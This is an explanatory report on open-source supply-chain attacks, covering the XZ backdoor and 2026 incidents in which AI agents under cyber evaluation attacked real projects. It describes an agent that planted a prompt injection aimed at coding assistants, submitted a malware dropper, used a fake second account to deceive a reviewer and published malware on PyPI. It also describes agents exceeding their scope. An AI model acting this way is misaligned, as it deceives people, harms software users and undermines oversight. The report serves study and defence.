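# AI-driven supply-chain attacks on open-source software

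## How open-source projects accept code, and how the XZ backdoor got in

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites estimates that 90% of applications have open-source components. In a software supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software, or with how people build or distribute it, to reach the people who use it. Open-source projects are exposed to such attacks because they accept code from strangers, and because thousands of larger programs can include the same small project.

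Until recently, people carried out these attacks, but an AI agent can now write a code change, propose it and answer questions about it. An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human input. Most documented cases of agents doing this with harmful code date from 2026. One agent tried to get malware into a project named myNetwork during a cyber evaluation, which tests how well an AI model can carry out hacking tasks, normally on simulated targets. The ways into a project existed before AI agents, and the human attack on XZ Utils between 2021 and 2024 used them with unusual patience.

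### From a stranger's proposal to a user's machine

Suppose a programmer finds that a free tool for shrinking photographs crashes on long file names. The tool's code is in a repository, a shared store that keeps every version of every file, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. The programmer copies the repository, fixes the bug and records the fix as a commit, which is a saved set of changes with a short explanation and whatever author name the programmer typed.

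An outside programmer can't change a project's code directly, so they open a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge or refuse. A maintainer has the right to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. A small project may have only one maintainer, who does the work unpaid after a day job.

The automated build system, also called continuous integration (CI), then builds the program with the change in it and runs the project's tests. Meanwhile, somebody reads the change to check whether it does what its author says, whether the project wants it, and whether it could break something else. Some projects add an AI reviewer, an AI system that reads proposed changes and flags, refuses or repairs them. If the maintainer is satisfied, they merge the pull request, which means accepting the change into the project's code.

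Most users get the correction only when the maintainer publishes a release, a numbered version packed into an archive. The archive often contains files that the repository lacks, because packing tools generate some of them. This is normally harmless, but it mattered a great deal in the XZ case. The release then reaches users by one of two routes. One is a package registry, a public store from which developers install packages, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript or RubyGems for Ruby. The other is a Linux distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, which is a complete operating system assembled from thousands of packages. The distribution's staff or volunteers fetch the release, rebuild it and send it out as an update. By either route, many people receive the photo tool without asking for it, because it is a dependency, a package that another program needs to run.

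An attacker can enter this path at four places.

- The merge decision. The attacker sends a change that looks useful and hopes the maintainer accepts it. The change need not contain the malware. It may hold only a dropper, a small piece of code whose purpose is to fetch and run malware. Attackers often combine this with social engineering, which means getting a person to do something harmful by deceiving or pressing them.
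- The build system. To test a proposal, a build system has to run it, sometimes before any person has read it. If the same system holds the keys for publishing releases, an attacker's code may be able to reach them. Where an AI system takes part in building or reviewing, prompt injection is a further risk: text planted where an AI system will read it, meant to make the system follow the attacker's instructions.
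- The maintainer's account. Whoever controls it can merge and publish without asking anyone. An attacker can steal the password, or can become a maintainer by earning the role.
- The package registry. Anyone with an account can publish a new package there, and no project's maintainer has to approve it. The attacker needs only somebody, or some program, to install it.

Attackers have already tried several of these routes on widely used projects. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) lists malicious commits, doctored release packages and compromised dependencies as the routes used for known backdoors (hidden code that gives someone secret access). According to the paper, only luck and manual review stopped those attempts.

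### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools built around the library liblzma. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, alone for most of that time.

The compression library liblzma was a useful target because, on some Linux distributions, its code ran inside OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly. However, Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to report its status to systemd, the software that starts and stops services, and systemd's own library depended on liblzma.

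In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the human side of the attack from public emails and commits. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a patch, the email counterpart of a pull request, that added a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, and Cox finds nothing wrong with them even in hindsight. Collin merged the first commit under Jia Tan's email address in February 2022.

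In April someone using the name "Jigar Kumar" complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had by then accepted four others. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for the delays and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Six days later Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens then expressed sympathy over Collin's health and asked in the same message why Collin did not hand the project on. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

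Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets, false accounts that pose as independent people, though the evidence is circumstantial. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and they were never used to write to the list again. Przymus and Durieux examined 307 mailing-list messages and 1,020 commits. They found the same narrow pattern of activity in several accounts but no direct link between them.

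The handover took months. In November 2022 Collin redirected bug reports to an address that reached both him and Jia Tan. Jia Tan was merging changes without help by 30 December and published a first release on 18 March 2023. Two days later Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-hunting service for open-source projects, so that its reports on XZ went to Jia Tan. In June 2023 another newcomer, "Hans Jansen", contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later used as its point of attachment. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether Jansen was part of the plot. Cox is more suspicious because Jansen returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version.

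On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan merged the main part of the backdoor, disguised as test data. Compression projects keep deliberately damaged files to test how their software handles them, and reviewers have no readable source to compare such files with. Release 5.6.0 came out the next day. Its archive contained an altered build script that was not in the repository, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it. When Debian or a similar distribution built its package, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to liblzma. On an affected server, the holder of a specific private key could then run commands without logging in.

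Debian took 5.6.0 into its development version on 26 February, and Jia Tan began writing to a Fedora developer to get it adopted there too. But on 29 February a developer with no known connection to the affair proposed that systemd stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to trim its dependencies. This change would have defeated the attack, and systemd's maintainers merged it on 5 March. At about the same time, an automated tool began reporting memory errors in Red Hat's distributions that pointed to the backdoor's entry point. Jia Tan, the attacker, was also the person responsible for responding to these reports. He published a supposed fix, then a second release, 5.6.1, on 9 March, with a reworked backdoor that no longer caused the errors.

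Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, came across the backdoor after he noticed that remote logins on a Debian development system were using too much processor time and saw the memory errors. His public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), shows that a failed login took 0.3 seconds before the new library was installed and 0.8 seconds afterward. He first suspected Debian's own packaging, then traced the fault to the XZ releases themselves. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, alerted Debian and the other distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and the public a day later.

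By then, most of the affected distributions had included the bad versions only in pre-release editions. Debian went back to an older version and rebuilt its build machines. Red Hat found no sign of further tampering but still reinstalled every company machine that ran the affected Fedora versions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account and, for five days, Collin's. Collin then had to go back through almost three years of commits.

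Fortune (2024) reported in mid-April that nobody knew who Jia Tan was, and that a state was probably behind the operation. The public evidence for a state is thin. In a preliminary count on the mailing-list archive Openwall (2024), about 85% of Jia Tan's commits were timestamped between noon and 5 p.m. Coordinated Universal Time, which would fit one person or a team working regular hours. Its author was unsure of the analysis, and senders can change a commit's timestamp because it comes from their own computer's clock. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, judged the operation patient and planned in advance, though "somewhat clumsily executed".

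### Similar approaches to other projects

Two weeks after Freund's report, two industry bodies warned that XZ might not be the only target. They were the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many widely used JavaScript projects. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails to an OpenJS council, sent under different names with overlapping GitHub-linked email addresses. The senders begged OpenJS to update one of its popular projects to fix critical vulnerabilities, which they did not specify. They also asked to be made maintainers, although they had done very little for the project. OpenJS gave none of them access. Its staff also recognised a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation, and alerted OpenJS leaders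 and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

The alert contains no proof that these senders were connected to Jia Tan, or even that they meant harm. Its evidence is the resemblance. It is still a useful description of how such pressure looks to the maintainer receiving it. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam tell maintainers to be wary of unknown people who ask for maintainer status, other unknown people who vouch for them, unreadable files in a pull request, and urgency that would cut a review short. They also advise maintainers to notice how an exchange makes them feel, because messages that cause self-doubt or a sense of not doing enough may be part of an attack. Kumar's and Ens's emails to Collin closely match this description.

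Such approaches have continued. In April 2026, Robinson sent a high-severity warning through an OpenSSF mailing list about a social engineering campaign against open-source developers on Slack, a workplace chat service (*Potential Malicious Campaign Underway Targeting Open Source Developers via Slack*, 2026).

### The University of Minnesota's test of Linux reviewers

The XZ attack shows what an attacker can do after becoming a maintainer. A few years earlier, two researchers at the University of Minnesota had asked whether a stranger could get a harmful change past review. They chose the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors to the kernel email their patches, and the maintainers of each part check them by hand or with tools.

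In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu noted that a security hole usually needs several conditions at once. One common kind occurs when a program releases memory and then uses it again. If the code already contains half of that mistake, a patch of a few lines can add the other half while fixing a real but trivial bug. Wu and Lu called such patches "hypocrite commits". Their software listed thousands of candidate places for them in the kernel. They checked 200 by hand, chose three, and wrote a patch of fewer than five lines for each.

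In August 2020, Wu and Lu sent the patches under false identities. They explained in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) that as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would reveal the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. They reported that this safeguard worked in all three cases and that the experiment proved the danger was practical.

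The record supports much less than that. The paper had been accepted at the 2021 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, whose programme committee later reviewed the patches. The committee found five (IEEE S&P, 2021): one sent by accident, one that was valid and went into the kernel, and three with real flaws, all of which the maintainers turned down. They may have turned some of those down for reasons unrelated to the planted bugs. The committee called parts of the paper's description misleading and saw no convincing evidence for its main claims. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, wrote in his slides *Trust and the Linux kernel* (2025) that maintainers had caught every bad patch and that the development model works, but he also wrote, "We got lucky."

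Three patches are too few to measure how often review fails. The paper's other evidence comes from older memory bugs of the same kind, which contributors had presumably introduced by mistake. Wu and Lu compared the bugs that kernel reviewers had blocked with those that got through and were found later. By that count, reviewers stopped 56.6% of an ordinary baseline group, but only 19.4% of the bugs that involved several parts of the program running at the same time. The true rates would be lower still, they argued, since some bugs that got through remain undiscovered. These figures are some evidence of how hard review is, but little evidence of how well it stops deliberate attackers, who can choose the places that are hardest to review and also have to explain themselves to a maintainer.

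The kernel developers were angry mostly because the researchers had experimented on volunteers without asking for their consent. The researchers had also gone to their university's ethics board only after critics objected. In April 2021 a different member of the group sent another faulty patch. Its author said a new analysis tool was responsible, but Kroah-Hartman did not believe this. Edge (2021) reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that Kroah-Hartman prepared to reverse 190 of the university's earlier commits and told maintainers to reject anything from its addresses by default. Another kernel developer, Guenter Roeck, told the researchers that they had made him "much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes" from people he did not know.

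Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April and apologised. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, organised a second review of 435 commits from the university. Kroah-Hartman says 95 developers helped. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 349 commits were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and later commits had already repaired 25. Those 64 faulty commits were almost certainly honest mistakes, which shows how little reviewers can infer about intent from a bad patch. The kernel's rules now require developers' consent for experiments on their behaviour.

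### What the XZ attack cost the attacker

The Minnesota patches were cheap. One researcher did the selection and the experiments within a week, and no flawed patch got in. The XZ attacker did get in, at a very different price. Cox's dates give the pace:

| Step | Date | Time since the first patch |
|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan's first patch | 29 October 2021 | – |
| First email pressing Collin | 22 April 2022 | 6 months |
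| Jia Tan merges changes directly | 30 December 2022 | 14 months |
| Jia Tan's first release | 18 March 2023 | 17 months |
| First release with the backdoor | 24 February 2024 | 28 months |
| Freund's private report | 28 March 2024 | 29 months |

The backdoored releases were therefore in circulation for less than five weeks, after more than two years of preparation. (Przymus and Durieux put the whole affair at 2.6 years, but their own start and end dates give about 2.4.)

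Most of that time went into useful work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) credits Jia Tan with more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits in XZ. The largest share of the rest was documentation and translation, which attract little scrutiny and keep a contributor visible. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, announced releases, answered users' questions and maintained the build system. Somebody also had to write the sockpuppets' emails and build a backdoor in XZ that worked inside a separate program. No source establishes how many people shared this work or how many hours it took.

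Some of the attacker's work was already partly automated. Jia Tan used a grammar checker to find small errors to correct, and Przymus and Durieux suspect machine translation, or copying from other projects, because the translations covered more languages than one person was likely to know. They expect language models to make such contributions even easier to produce. The time needed to gain trust is harder to shorten, because Collin decided when to trust a stranger, and he took more than a year to do so, even under pressure. The attacker had also done nearly all of this work under a single name, which became useless on the day Freund published his report.

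## The AI agent that tried to get malware merged during a UK government test

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent in one of its own cyber evaluations had been trying to get malware into myNetwork, a real open-source network scanner. AISI is a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Like the XZ attacker, the agent tried to influence the decision to merge and used a sockpuppet to pressure the maintainer, but it did not spend years earning trust first, and its whole run lasted 34.5 hours. A student looking for projects to help with recognised the malware, and the maintainer refused the change.

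### How the institute set up the test

The institute measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that resemble a real organisation's. An agent has to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data, known as the flag. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, staff ran seven models 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* adds that both were versions of a range called "Doing Life". Each agent had a virtual machine with standard hacking tools and worked without human intervention.

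Staff had given the agents internet access because they needed it to download tools, and because the institute wanted to see what a model could do with the same access as a capable human attacker. Staff had also switched off the providers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. The institute says both choices had been common practice in such evaluations, and that the public does not get the models in this form.

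Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, who later investigated the incident for the institute, reproduce the system prompt (the standing text that a model receives before its task) in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The prompt described the model as a cybersecurity expert in a competition and instructed it to try different methods if the first one failed. The task put a few addresses within the test network off limits, but nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet outside it.

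### A mistaken target

The agent in the most serious run used Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work. The agent kept looking for a way into the range, and eventually searched the public internet for anything related to the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it found a GitHub repository whose name matched a keyword from the range's fictional theme. That repository led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the range's stored record of recent internet look-ups.

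Both matches were weak coincidences. The agent had found the repository by searching for the theme words, so it was bound to find something that matched them. The look-ups were for widely used services. Neither developer had any connection with the institute or the test.

Based on this, the agent planned to tamper with the second developer's software. It expected a machine inside the range to download the next release automatically, which would let the agent take control of that machine. But nothing in the range used the software, so a successful attack would have harmed strangers without bringing the agent any closer to the flag.

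A process called compaction may have helped the mistake last. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during long tasks the software that runs it periodically replaces the full history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the summary in this run described the real developers as "personas" and parts of the real internet as simulated. A guess from early in the run could therefore appear hours later as an established fact.

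### The pull request and the pressure on the maintainer

The agent researched both developers, collected their email addresses and studied their past activity to estimate when its target would be online. It first tried to bypass the maintainer by posting a bug report with a hidden prompt injection on myPhotos, another project by the same developer. In the hidden text, it addressed three AI coding agents by name (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) and told them to download and run a script. In notes reproduced by Järviniemi and colleagues, the agent listed a pull request as the fallback if the bug report failed.

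The pull request to myNetwork contained a working fix for a real bug, but it also contained a dropper. If the maintainer had merged the pull request, the malware would have reached anyone who worked on the code and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded the installers. According to The Hacker News, there were three successive versions of the malicious code. The agent replaced each of the first two after someone publicly objected to it.

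Meanwhile, the agent messaged people directly through a file-transfer service, using invented names. Gooding lists five messages, two of which carried malware, while the others urged the maintainer to merge the change and publish a release. The institute could not establish whether anyone opened them. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, some of the emails were meant to capture GitHub credentials so that the agent could merge the pull request itself.

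### Sinan Can Demir's objection

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had applied for more than 20 internships over the summer and got none. He decided to build a record of contributions on GitHub, which some employers look at. He said in a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management that he had found a set of projects that seemed to need help. In one of them, he read a change proposed by a user called miraholt31 and posted a warning that "The PR contains a hidden malware dropper."

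The agent, writing as miraholt31, denied it and claimed that the suspicious code was left over from private testing. It changed the code, rewrote the proposal's history so that the earlier version no longer showed, and kept asking the maintainer to merge the proposal. Then a second account joined in under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork. This account said it had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it for its independent verification.

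*Incident Report*, a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) with the same title as the institute's, describes a figure from the technical report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning at this point. The agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This is the clearest evidence that the agent used the second account to deceive.

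Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". In their alert two years earlier, OpenSSF and OpenJS had warned maintainers about messages that cause this kind of self-doubt. Demir was a bystander with no authority over the project, and he could easily have dropped the matter.

To check his judgement, Demir ran the code in a container, an environment closed off from the rest of his computer, and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him assess it. Both checks confirmed that the code was malicious. Reports differ on when he ran it. Gooding places the test before his warning, while SC Media places it after the two accounts had answered. During the test the agent could briefly run commands inside the container, but it did not reach the rest of the computer or obtain any credentials. On an unprotected machine, it would probably have done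 both.

Demir held firm, and the maintainer closed the pull request "for security reasons". Reuters checked his story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time but could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether the maintainer would have spotted the dropper alone. In its post, the institute credits a human maintainer with catching the code and separately mentions that a member of the public opened it in isolation. In the Reuters account, Demir raised the alarm and the maintainer eventually agreed with him. On that account, the attack's failure looks more like luck, since Demir was there only because he needed something to put on his CV. The institute judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

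Demir believed throughout that he was arguing with a human hacker. He learned otherwise when the institute got in touch.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The institute was not watching the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then searched all 122 runs, totalling 212,840 messages, with automated scans and by hand.

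They found 19 actions beyond the test's intended scope, in 10 of the runs. The institute published the totals and the number of runs for two of the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs affected, and subtraction gives the rest.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
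| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The last column counts actions, meaning whatever the reviewers counted as a separate step, and most of the 19 came from one agent pursuing one plan. An agent that makes one bad decision and acts on it for a day will take many actions, while one that makes the same decision but gives up after an hour will take one or two. The count for Mythos 5 is more than eight times that for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't show that it misbehaved more than eight times as often.

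Counting runs gives a better comparison. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The runs were neither alike nor independent of each other; if they had been, a gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance. Some runs had faulty prompts, and The Hacker News points out that the technical report does not establish that the two models worked under matching conditions. Misconduct in one run also made misconduct in another easier. Gooding reports that one Mythos 5 agent left a GitHub credential in public view, and that agents in other runs found it and took control of the account. They used a shared repository as a message board and left instructions there for later agents.

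The same Mythos 5 run had the widest direct effect on outside systems. The agent put malicious code into repositories, and when Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies, processed them, the code ran inside at least 53 of the service's containers. The institute found no sign that the code escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's underlying systems. GitHub later suspended the agent's account, and the agent appealed while posing as a human.

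In October, Järviniemi and colleagues compared the models more fairly by giving eight of them the same 100 invented hacking challenges. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of many failed attempts to break into it. Another AI model simulated everything the agent dealt with, including computers and websites, so nothing could reach the real internet. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer.

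| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
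| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's rate was far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, as the July runs had suggested. These rates come from frustrated agents in hacking contests, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The last column matters because a model that holds back for practical reasons might attack when it faces fewer obstacles. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of room for text before the test ended.

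The newer Anthropic models look much better than Mythos 5, but they may not be. They were far more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may behave differently in real work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the training. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

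### Whether the agent knew that its targets were real

In August the institute called the evidence on this question mixed. SC Media, drawing on the technical report, writes that the agent sometimes reasoned as if its surroundings were real and sometimes as if they were part of the test. The record of its reasoning also contains a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusal came from a separate model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning.

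In their October investigation, they tried to settle the question by experiment. They took the agent's summary from just before it submitted the pull request and removed the misleading words, such as "personas". Then they added up to 16 corrections, including statements that the target's account was older than the exercise, that the link to the range was a coincidence of names, that nothing in the range used the software, and that the attack would have real consequences for real people. Starting from each version, they either let the model continue with simulated tools or stopped it and asked about the maintainer.

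After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the corrections made no difference when the researchers let it carry on with the task. It attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 trials, even when given all 16 corrections. Five other models also went on attacking, though less consistently, in situations where they said it would do real harm, but Opus 5.5 never did. The size of the gap between a model's answers and its actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

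Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the repository named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted character. Many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, it argued that the date, 2026, showed that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. It also argued that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that the attack was the intended solution.

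Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depended partly on which ones would let it finish the task acceptably. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments from the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on, although the evidence it encountered mostly suggested that the maintainer was real.

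The case is fairly strong, but it has weak points. The researchers knew the right answer when they compiled their list, and a poor argument is easier to miss when its conclusion is true. The maintainer in the experiments really was simulated, even if Mythos 5 rarely questioned its tools' results. All of this evidence is text the model produced about itself, which may not reflect what drove its actions.

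There may be no single answer to whether the agent "knew" its targets were real. That information was available to it, and Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion from similar information when asked. But while it was working on the task, that conclusion had little influence on what it did. In the trials where Mythos 5 attacked, it often did not consider harm to real people.

### Why it happened

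The agent did all this to solve the range, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The institute begins its explanation with these two points and then discusses its own mistakes.

One explanation is a faulty prompt. SC Media reports that agents on the newer, harder version of the range received the prompt for the older one. According to Gooding, in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, this prompt put the intended way in out of scope. The agent therefore had no permitted way to solve the task, but was instructed to keep trying. The institute thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive methods. It adds that this does not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

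Open internet access let the agent act on a bad plan by messaging real people. The institute had accepted that risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It had also set no rules for dealing with outsiders, because it was unclear whether a model with alignment training needed them.

Järviniemi and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what a rule might have achieved. When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack the two developers, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 trials, compared with all 25 without it. A plain prohibition worked far better than 16 facts about who the targets were. A rule in the original instructions might be more effective than one in a summary.

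Live monitoring could have stopped the agent much sooner. A general system for detecting unusual traffic raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions. However, a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning might have missed this attack. Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. Monitoring is likely to be more reliable if it also checks the agent's actions, such as opening an account on a real website.

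The institute has since begun to restrict internet access, monitor runs as they happen and check that its tasks can be solved as intended. It no longer relies on the model's good behaviour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### A new kind of deception, or a predictable result

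The institute wrote in its technical report that it had never before seen deception this severe aimed at a real person, in the real world and without prompting. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agent had gone from "autonomous hacking to interactive deception". Disclosures in the preceding weeks had revealed that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into real systems, and that Anthropic's models had compromised three organisations during tests, in one case through a malicious package on PyPI. According to The Record, the institute believes that neither case involved deceiving people, and that earlier cases of deception documented by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, were aimed at automated graders.

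Willison was surprised that the institute had run the agents with unrestricted network access. With that access and the classifiers off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute took a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She traced the behaviour to an old problem in machine learning, in which systems find shortcuts that achieve the stated goal but defeat its purpose. She argued that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. She was more worried about people who will equip agents to do harm on purpose.

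Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts that monitoring should have been in place, but he does not think the set-up fully explains the incident. He told the magazine that agents from several developers have now taken routes their operators had not authorised, even though the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it. To him, this suggests a persistent problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to grouping the incidents together, because OpenAI's agents broke out while the institute's only used the access they had. He thought the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

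Willison is right about how the attack reached the public, since neither developer would have heard from the agent on a closed network. His explanation accounts less well for the differences between models. Five of the seven attempted no such attack in their 44 runs in July, and in October the same simulated challenges produced attack rates from 0% to 60%. It also doesn't explain why the agent invented a witness after Demir's warning when it could have abandoned the pull request. The institute's claim of novelty needs qualifying too, because Kumar and Ens had used much the same methods on Lasse Collin in 2022. The new element is that a model chose them without instructions to deceive. Anthropic, whose product was at fault, does not attribute everything to the test conditions. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the company considered its model's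 behaviour severe.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the new models' power. In the case of myNetwork, the evidence is against this. Demir had no connection with the institute or the companies, and Reuters confirmed his exchange with the agent from records made before the institute published anything.

Most of what the public knows about the agent's reasoning still comes from the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model. They compared findings as they worked but published separate analyses. In August the institute said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and by October it was giving METR the transcripts. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR that covers the company's own incidents, not this one.

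## Packages that AI agents published on PyPI and RubyGems

The myNetwork attack failed because the project's maintainer could refuse the change. Nobody can refuse a new package on a package registry, so an attacker who publishes one doesn't need to fix a real bug, answer a reviewer's questions or invent a satisfied user.

The attacker still depends on others installing the package, but automated systems often do so. Security companies download new packages to check them for malware, and documentation sites download them to build manuals. Both tasks can involve running the package's code. Registries look for malware and remove it, but mostly after publication, when other people's machines may already have run it.

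In 2026, an Anthropic model that had been told to break into a simulated company published a harmful package on PyPI. The same year, OpenAI's agents published more than 2,000 harmful packages on RubyGems. According to OpenAI, these agents were doing harmless work.

### The package that Mythos 5 put on PyPI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share machine-learning models. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation,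 and one of the other two went through PyPI.

The model in the PyPI run was Mythos 5, which also attacked myNetwork. As in the UK test, its task was to capture a flag. Irregular, a company that runs such evaluations for AI developers, had supplied the environment. According to the prompt, the environment was simulated and the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company had noticed. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

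Mythos 5 found a made-up company's setup instructions for new developers among the simulated files. The instructions directed employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's machines would install it and run whatever it contained. This could well have worked against a real company with the same mistake in its instructions. Because this company was made up, the only machines that could install the package belonged to strangers.

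To register a PyPI account, the model needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number. It looked for a free number, found none, and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. Eventually it got an email address without a phone number, registered and uploaded the malware. Anthropic comments that a human participant who had to go this far would probably have realised that the package was real.

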